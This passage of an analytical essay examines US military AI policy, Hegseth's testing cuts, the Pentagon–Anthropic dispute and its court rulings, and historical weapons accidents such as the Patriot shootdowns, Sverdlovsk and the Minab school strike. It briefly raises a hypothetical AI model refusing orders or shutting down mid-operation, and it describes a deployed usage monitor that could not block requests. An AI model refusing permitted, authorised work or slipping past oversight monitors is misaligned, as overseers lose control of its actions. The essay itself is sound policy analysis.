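Hegseth said that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Speed was therefore only one of his reasons, and the administration was cutting staff across the government at the time. CNN reported that the office's recent decision to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, may also have motivated the cut.

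The United States has also cut testing when it had no serious rival. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the services had lost much of their testing expertise during the 1990s. The Air Force had cut its test staff by about 15 per cent and the number of engineers in its programme offices by about 60 per cent. The Soviet Union had collapsed and budgets were falling, so rivalry cannot explain those losses. Governments trying to save money often cut testing first, because its benefits are hard to see until something goes wrong.

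The rules on autonomous weapons have been more durable. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires realistic tests of a weapon's hardware and software. Senior officials must review most new lethal autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. But the directive is Pentagon policy rather than law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive parts of it. The board cannot waive the operational tests that federal law requires for major weapons programmes, though many AI purchases are too small to fall under that requirement.

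On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a wider order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it requires an update of the policy on autonomous weapons and makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for how the armed forces use AI. According to Washinmura's *White House to Accelerate AI for National Security* (2026), the update was due within 90 days, by 3 September. The 2023 directive applies until a new version takes effect. The update could tighten or loosen the rules, because weapons have changed a great deal since 2023.

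NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum from Joe Biden's presidency. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Trump's stated reasons had little to do with foreign rivals. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* reports his complaint that the old memorandum had imposed "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

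Parts of NSPM-11 favour caution. It requires the systems that agencies deploy to be robust, steerable and controllable, and it asks major developers to volunteer powerful models for government security tests before release. It also plans a test range for national security AI, although MeriTalk notes that this depends on money from Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

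Congress's two armed services committees have also proposed safeguards for military AI. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, their versions of the 2026 defence bill would have the Pentagon create rules for governing AI and teams to assess its models, as well as buy more commercial AI.

### The dispute with Anthropic

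Anthropic, the maker of Claude, asked for more caution than the Pentagon would accept. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

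The limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the armed forces used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The version for national security customers included a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on Claude's use before the model could be added to GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

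Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised them. He demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. Lin later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

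Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The attack on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

#### What the judges decided

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, because they answer to the public and a company does not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump research group, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Another argument for the government's position is safety, since a model that refuses an order during an operation could get soldiers killed.

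Two courts reached opposite conclusions, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the ban, writing that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding a company a saboteur for disagreeing with the government, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, and that its lawyers had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

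On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

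At the same hearing, Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability justifies excluding Claude, it is also a reason to thoroughly test Claude's replacements, which are the same general kind of network. Such testing is hard to reconcile with a strategy that treats testing rules as obstacles.

#### The removal of Claude

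The rulings did not stop the Pentagon from removing Claude, because the department can choose its suppliers whether or not it calls them dangerous. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that a memo of 2 April set a department-wide deadline of 29 September for the removal. The memo was almost identical to one from March but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, possibly because Lin had blocked the ban a week before the April memo. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish removing Claude by 1 September.

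Michael told Vincent that by 10 September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved months before. He said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He did not mention error rates, which also need to be low in a targeting system. He made a good case for having several suppliers, saying that depending on one model had been a mistake because any supplier might fall behind.

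The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic made it harder for a supplier to insist on limits. NSPM-11 went further by telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use. However, Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The government's exception for itself is hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company would sabotage its models.

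Rivalry with China does not explain this dispute well. In a letter quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), former officials and military leaders objected that Congress had meant the designation for companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow". Trump's announcement called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and did not mention China. Competition among AI companies also mattered, because Hegseth could do without Anthropic only while its competitors were willing to accept his terms. The war then helped the government in court. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's access to AI "during an active military conflict".

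### What the companies promised

AI companies have cited competition more directly when loosening their own safety rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their dangers. It withdrew that unilateral commitment in February 2026, the same month it refused Hegseth's terms. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. His reasoning resembles that of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

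OpenAI had adopted a similar position in April 2025, when it reserved the right in its revised safety framework to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment. Those competitors could be Chinese, but most of the strongest are American.

Google is a better example of a company responding to rivalry between states. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In a post about the change, two senior executives referred to a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Google also had a commercial reason to drop the pledge, since defence contracts are valuable. When it left Project Maven in 2018, it faced the same foreign rivals but had less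 interest in military work.

Companies can still choose to slow down. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but on 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its competitors were still at work, and he wrote that no accident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

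The delay was short, however, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A voluntary delay is also easier to abandon than a public commitment, and outsiders cannot rely on it when deciding how careful to be.

### Evidence from China and Russia

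Nobody has published a Chinese or Russian equivalent of Hegseth's memorandum. Neither country has courts that would force the defence ministry to release its correspondence with a supplier, or an independent legislature that receives reports from weapons testers. Much of the evidence of American carelessness is public because American institutions disclose it, so its abundance does not prove that the United States is the least careful of the three.

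In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University examined dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. The officers and defence researchers who wrote them feared that the systems would be hard to trust and easy to deceive, and that the army lacked the data and testing methods it needed. Some also feared that AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. The articles show that Chinese experts know about the dangers, but not whether commanders listen to them. A researcher who describes a gap in testing may also be hoping for money to fill it.

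Chinese scholars follow American policy closely. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai analysed NSPM-11 and linked one of its clauses to the dispute with Anthropic. If Chinese officials conclude that the United States has put speed first, they may feel pressure to do the same. However, there is no public evidence that they have changed any testing rules for this reason.

The best-known recent failure of quality control in China does not appear to have been caused by foreign competition. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that, according to American intelligence, some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel because of corruption. If the report is right, inspectors missed or concealed a very basic fault.

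There is more evidence of hurried fielding from Russia, most of it from wars. In 2018 Russia tested the Uran-9, a remotely controlled armoured vehicle, in Syria. Russian military researchers later reported that its operators repeatedly lost contact with it and that its gun and sights performed badly. The vehicle entered service the following year, after its makers said they had fixed the problems. The trial did at least reveal the faults, and the researchers were able to discuss them publicly.

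Outsiders have found it harder to judge how carefully Russia tests its weapons since 2022, when it became a crime there to "discredit" the armed forces. Russian units have put new drones, jammers and guidance software into combat within weeks, and the V2U drone, which can reportedly choose its own targets, reached the front while its makers were still changing it. Outsiders learn about such weapons mainly from wreckage, but they cannot tell from it how many tests the makers ran, and Ukraine's government has its own reasons to publicise what it finds.

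Russia and Ukraine are fielding new weapons quickly, probably more because their soldiers need them to survive the war than because of a contest with the United States or China. A Russian unit that waits three months for a better-tested drone may lose men in the meantime, and by then Ukraine may have found a way to jam the drone. Ukraine fields new weapons as quickly as Russia does, although it is not competing to be a great power.

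### The NSA and code-breaking research

Rivalry can also make a government more careful. In early December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

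*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

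The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Both detailed accounts rely on unnamed people, and an intelligence agency has reasons to play down such a request whether or not it made one. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of the story on 5 December, when they announced they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

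If the request was real, fear of China led to more caution, the opposite of its effect in Hegseth's memorandum. A faster drone programme mainly strengthens the country that runs it, while a method for breaking encryption could help whoever steals it, and the United States has many secrets to lose. Joy gave a similar explanation for the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The NSA may also have had a less cautious motive, since breaking foreign codes is part of its job and a small team working closely with it could give it a new method before anyone else had one.

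VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The NSA is part of the department that Hegseth told to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. The two policies are compatible because the 30 days begin only once a model is public, and the NSA can hold back a dangerous model before then.

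## Accidents with weapons and dangerous research

Cutting testing makes accidents more likely, but armed forces also have accidents when they are not rushed. Showing that rivalry between states causes accidents requires examining particular cases to see whether each accident would have happened without it.

Richard Danzig, who was navy secretary under President Clinton, made the best-known argument that a race for better weapons leads to more accidents. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, he accepted that the United States had good reasons to want better technology than its adversaries but denied that superiority would make it secure.

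Danzig argued that AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems are so complex that their parts can affect one another in ways no designer planned, and so opaque that operators cannot always see what has gone wrong. Because these technologies are new, engineers have few past failures to learn from. They also interact with other systems, including those of foreign armed forces. He thought it most reasonable to expect accidents, sabotage and unplanned effects of these interactions.

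He then argued that such technologies almost always spread soon after their invention, so American advances would reach other states, often ones with lower safety standards and less money for safety. Deterrence would not help, because a threat of retaliation can discourage an attack but not a mistake. He also expected keeping "humans in the loop" to help little, and less over time. If he was right, its own caution would not be enough to protect the United States.

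In April 2017, hackers published EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency had developed to break into Windows computers. Within about two months, North Korea had used it in the WannaCry attack and Russia had used it in NotPetya. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but the program spread around the world and hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

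However, software costs nothing to copy, whereas few states can build an advanced air defence system or run a large biological weapons plant. Danzig's assumption that other states would be less careful than the United States also looks weaker after the Pentagon halved the staff of its testing office in 2025.

Danzig now wants the Pentagon to move faster. In July 2025, he said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the department did not need a wake-up call about AI but needed "to get out of bed". AI can automate attacks on software and repairs to it, so a country that repairs its systems first gains a large but short-lived advantage. Repairing one's own software quickly fits his earlier warning because it is a form of caution. But he also saw an advantage in planting hidden means of attack in an opponent's software, and these could easily cause the kind of unplanned interaction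 he had warned about.

### Whether complex systems are bound to fail

Danzig's claim about complexity resembles a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow published in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow was trying to explain the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

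Perrow argued that such accidents are most likely in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, faults in separate parts can combine in ways that operators do not expect and cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so quickly from the one before that nobody has time to work out what is happening. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. He contrasted them with simpler accidents, in which one part fails and the consequences are easy to foresee. Extra safety devices can increase the risk of normal accidents by adding parts that might interact.

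Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. From the 1980s they studied organisations, such as air traffic control centres and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, keep spare people and equipment, and encourage staff to report their own mistakes. In an emergency, they let whoever knows most about the problem make the decision. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt flight operations.

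In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear forces. He found false alarms and other close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better, although there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. He also found that officials had often hidden or played down mistakes, which prevented others from learning from them.

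The two theories disagree about how much good management can achieve, but both suggest that haste is dangerous. A force that tries to decide faster than its enemy removes the pauses in which someone might notice an error, which makes its systems more tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms. It also gets less of the practice that the Berkeley researchers thought safety depended on. A carrier crew launches aircraft almost every day at sea, but the crew of a newly delivered autonomous weapon may never have used it in combat.

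### Thirty programmes in three states

One state's care may not be enough to prevent a serious accident when several states run dangerous programmes. Suppose the United States, China and Russia each run ten such programmes, and each programme has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. The chance that all 30 avoid an accident for a year is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent, so the chance of at least one accident is about 26 per cent.

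| Change | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| One state halves the risk in its programmes | 22% |
| One state removes the risk from its programmes entirely | 18% |
| All three states halve their risks | 14% |
| All three states double their risks | 45% |
| All three states double the number of programmes, with no change in the risk of each | 45% |

Doubling the number of programmes raises the chance of an accident almost as much as doubling the risk in each one. A race can therefore cause more accidents even if nobody becomes less careful, because more people are doing dangerous work.

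The 1 per cent figure is invented, and Danzig thought that nobody could estimate the real risks reliably. The risks may also not be independent. If many programmes use the same AI model or electronic part, one hidden fault could affect them all at once. More years might then pass without an accident, but several accidents could happen in the same year.

The example also assumes that every accident harms every state. If an accident harms only the state that causes it, a state that halves its own risk cuts its danger from about 10 to 5 per cent a year, whatever its rivals do. Danzig's conclusion is therefore strongest for contagious diseases, self-spreading software and anything that might start a war, and much weaker for a drone that crashes on its own runway.

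### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The two aircraft were among the eleven targets that American units fired on in the war, making up 18 per cent of the total, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory.

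The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas protected by Patriots, and judged that Patriots had stopped eight of them and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles, while some 60 Patriot units were operating. This created millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, so even an error rate of one in a million could lead to several shootdowns.

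The Patriot crews ran the system largely in automatic mode and had learned to trust its software. The board thought this would be necessary under a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever properly fixed it. Patriot units also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters.

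Hawley found that the Army had known about some of the software's faults as well. Tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews' training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army often gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers and trained crews mainly through routine drills. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

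Perrow's theory partly fits the shootdowns, because several faults combined and the crews had very little time to decide. But the Army knew about the most important faults before the war, and a better-run organisation could have corrected them or at least warned the crews.

Military competition helps explain why Patriot was so automated. The Army designed it during the Cold War and added automation as threats became more sophisticated. Competition explains the neglect less well, because much of that neglect occurred in the 1990s, when the United States had no serious military rival, and because Iraq's missiles in 2003 were few and fairly slow.

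The Defense Science Board recommended that operators have more control over the Patriot system, but people can also make matters worse. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. A Navy inquiry found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them. The passengers might have survived if the crew had trusted the computers more. For Patriot, Hawley and the board therefore asked for both more human control and better training, including practice with confusing situations that crews had not been told to expect.

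### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American biologist Matthew Meselson led a team that interviewed victims' families and worked out where the victims had been. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, downwind of a military laboratory. Farm animals had died along the same line up to about 50 kilometres away, and wind records pointed to a release on 2 April.

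No Soviet or Russian government has published an inquiry into the cause of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. The best-known explanation comes from Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat. By his account, workers drying anthrax spores removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe. A supervisor left a note but did not record the removal in the official logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek was not there, and his date differs slightly from Matthew Meselson's, so his account is plausible but unconfirmed. Meselson's evidence that the laboratory released anthrax into the air is much stronger.

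If Alibek was right, this was one of Perrow's simpler accidents, because one part was missing and the result was easy to foresee. A second filter, or an alarm that stopped the dryers when air pressure changed, would probably have prevented the accident.

Secrecy then made the consequences worse. Antibiotics work best against inhaled anthrax when patients receive them early, but the military did not tell local doctors what had escaped. The KGB, the Soviet security service, later confiscated hospital records, which also kept other laboratories from learning about the accident.

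In 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland discovered that anthrax samples from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, were still alive, although Dugway was supposed to have killed the spores with radiation. The Pentagon found that Dugway had been sending live samples to scores of laboratories in the United States and abroad for about a decade. This was a basic mistake by a large, well-funded defensive programme. But the Maryland laboratory was free to report what it found, the Pentagon published a review, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

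Rivalry with the United States was one reason why the Soviet military was producing anthrax in a large city. The work broke the Biological Weapons Convention, so the government also had to hide it. Alibek wrote that the plant ran three shifts around the clock to supply the Soviet arsenal, so pressure to produce may have contributed to the mistake with the filter that released the spores. There is no evidence that anyone left out the filter to keep up with an American programme, and the same mistake could have happened in almost any factory.

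Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak stayed in one region. A contagious virus released through a similar lapse could have spread to other countries, including those the Soviet Union was arming against.

### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy tested drone boats in 2025. It wanted large numbers of cheap ones, partly to help stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The two-year deadline for Replicator, the Pentagon's drone programme, fell in August 2025.

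Reuters reported that month on two accidents off California. In one trial, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another ran into its side and jumped over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The towing boat's captain fell into the water but survived. A person familiar with the accidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

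This explanation comes from an unnamed source rather than an official inquiry, but it closely resembles what Perrow described. Parts built by different companies behaved unexpectedly when they had to work together. The Pentagon responded by pausing a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

The Pentagon had set a tight deadline because of China and was buying boats while suppliers were still getting the software to work, so rivalry probably contributed to the haste. It is harder to show that the rivalry caused the accidents, because new machines often fail in trials. The Navy holds trials partly to find faults before sailors' lives depend on the boats. The towing accident is more worrying than the collision because it put a person in danger.

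There were also domestic reasons for haste. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, attributes excessive confidence in new weapons to a "can-do" military culture, wishful thinking and competition among the American armed services. Managers also exaggerate what their programmes can achieve to win funding. These pressures would remain without the rivalry with China, but that rivalry gives managers a convincing argument for spending more and moving faster.

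### The school in Minab

The role of AI is most disputed in the most recent of these cases. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while other counts range from about 150 to 175.

The evidence that American forces were responsible is strong. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images and verified videos to show that a precision strike hit the school at about the same time as others hit the Iranian naval base next to it. One video shows an American-made Tomahawk missile striking the base. The newspaper reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had also found American forces responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and later promised to accept the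 Pentagon's findings.

The school had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard's compound, but the site had visibly changed long before the strike. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. People who had heard the preliminary inquiry's findings said that American commanders had used target coordinates based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*.

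#### Claims about warnings and AI

Several later reports suggest that the military could have caught the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets. The Decoder describes reports that the military had also missed a note identifying the site as a school, and that its intelligence databases had serious flaws.

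In September Bloomberg reported on the unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials who had taken part in it. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), they listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as causes. IBTimes UK's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), specifies that the cuts affected staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Both headlines go further than this evidence, because AI was only one of several causes and relying too much on a system does not mean that the system chose the school as a target.

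*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a different account in March, citing former military officials and others familiar with the bombing. They said the compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had failed to notice the new walls and entrance, or to record public information about the school. Albergotti argued that software comparing old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, might have prevented the strike.

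The two accounts are compatible. People may have put the bad information on the list, and Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, may then have passed it along so quickly and conveniently that nobody checked it. Albergotti's sources spoke six months before Bloomberg's report, and some may have wanted to defend military AI. The officials behind the Bloomberg report may have preferred to blame software rather than colleagues. Without the full review, outsiders cannot tell how much each cause mattered.

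Palantir, Maven's main contractor, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Claude model was also part of Maven. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He may well not have known, since Anthropic could not directly see such uses.

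#### The unreleased inquiry

The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. It had assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress said that he or she submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had kept it since, according to KEYT. In July, lawmakers again demanded publication, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff not to expect a release before the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

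The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reported in September that Central Command had nevertheless tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. This could help, since software can compare thousands of sites with current maps and images far faster than people can. But if officers ignored automatic warnings before the strike, as CNN's sources said, more warnings will achieve little unless someone is required to act on them.

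#### Speed, staff cuts and rivalry

The wish to overwhelm Iran on the first day explains the haste more directly than rivalry with China or Russia does. Iran is not one of the three great powers, and there is no public evidence that the military neglected to check the site because of either country. If one in every 1,000 entries on a target list is dangerously out of date, an attack on 1,000 targets will on average hit one such place. A slower campaign with the same list would leave more time to find the mistake.

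Rivalry may have indirectly influenced the Minab strike. Hegseth issued his memorandum on speed seven weeks before the war, but nobody has shown that it affected the officers who approved the strike. The staff cuts also fitted his general effort to shrink the Pentagon's oversight offices, an effort that had several motives besides competition.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm who had briefed the Patriot inquiry, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He thought that the greatest risk was failing to check the results afterwards, and that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features to protect civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made a related legal argument that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible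 precautions.

### How aircraft and nuclear weapons became safer

The history of military aviation suggests that competition need not make dangerous technology less safe. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954. By the 1990s they had cut their rate of serious accidents by more than 90%, and most of the improvement came during the Cold War. Angled carrier decks let a pilot who missed the landing cables fly off again without hitting parked aircraft. The Navy also standardised its procedures, trained crews on each type of aircraft before sending them to sea, and studied accidents systematically.

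Competition gave the Navy a reason to make these changes, because losing aircraft and pilots in accidents weakened it against the Soviet Union. But the improvement was not permanent. According to Pentagon figures given to Congress, the rate of the most serious military aviation accidents was about 55 per cent higher in the 2024 budget year than four years earlier. The rate rose as competition with China grew, but the likely causes also include ageing aircraft, inexperienced maintenance crews and pilots who flew too few hours.

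American nuclear weapons also became safer while the Soviet arsenal was growing. The Pentagon has listed 32 accidents involving these weapons between 1950 and 1980, only one of them after 1968. In the 1960s the Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Several crashed, and the crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material. The Air Force ended the flights after the Greenland crash. Engineers also developed explosives that fire or impact could not easily set off, and electrical systems designed to fail safely.

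The United States could stop the flights partly because it had missiles in underground silos and on submarines, which would survive an attack without being kept in the air. The arms race had produced some of these missiles. A newer weapon can therefore make a force safer as well as more powerful, as advocates of faster military AI often argue.

Aviation and nuclear safety improved over decades, and for much of that time engineers could study the same basic designs. Pilots and sailors also had a strong reason to report faults, since they were the most likely to die. But under Hegseth's order to deliver new AI models within 30 days of their release, a model may be out of date before investigators understand its first serious failure. The victims may also be foreign civilians, who cannot demand repairs from the Pentagon or its suppliers.

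## How a crisis could escalate

An accident in peacetime usually causes harm only once, but in a crisis between nuclear powers, the other side may respond to it, and that response may provoke another. Strategists use the term "escalation" when a conflict becomes more violent or spreads to new areas.

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly raises the stakes, for example by bombing its enemy's ports to make it give in. It is inadvertent when one side deliberately does something without knowing that the other side considers it an escalation. Suppose American aircraft, to protect themselves, destroyed a radar that China also used to detect nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders might conclude that the Americans were disabling their warning system before a nuclear strike. Escalation is accidental when it starts with something nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or a false alarm. Better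 engineering can prevent malfunctions, but not inadvertent escalation, which happens because commanders don't know what the enemy will consider an escalation.

A crisis is stable if neither side gains by striking first. Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of damage if its rival struck first, 80 if it struck first itself, and none if neither attacked. Striking first would reduce its expected damage only if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 80 per cent. If new technology let it destroy most of the rival's missiles, so that it would suffer only 40 units after striking first, that threshold would fall to 40 per cent. The rival can do the same calculation, so each side has to worry that the other will attack out of fear as well as ambition.

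Some people who want militaries to adopt AI faster accept that it could make crises less stable. In 2021 an American national commission on AI called for "military AI readiness by 2025". The Arms Control Association notes that the commissioners also warned of "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability", though they devoted only four of their report's 756 pages to ways of reducing the risk.

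### Less time to decide

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes. AI could create similar time pressure in conventional combat. Some Chinese scholars call fighting that is too fast for people to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) pointed out that competition might make handing control to machines seem necessary. People might then be unable to limit a war or end it.

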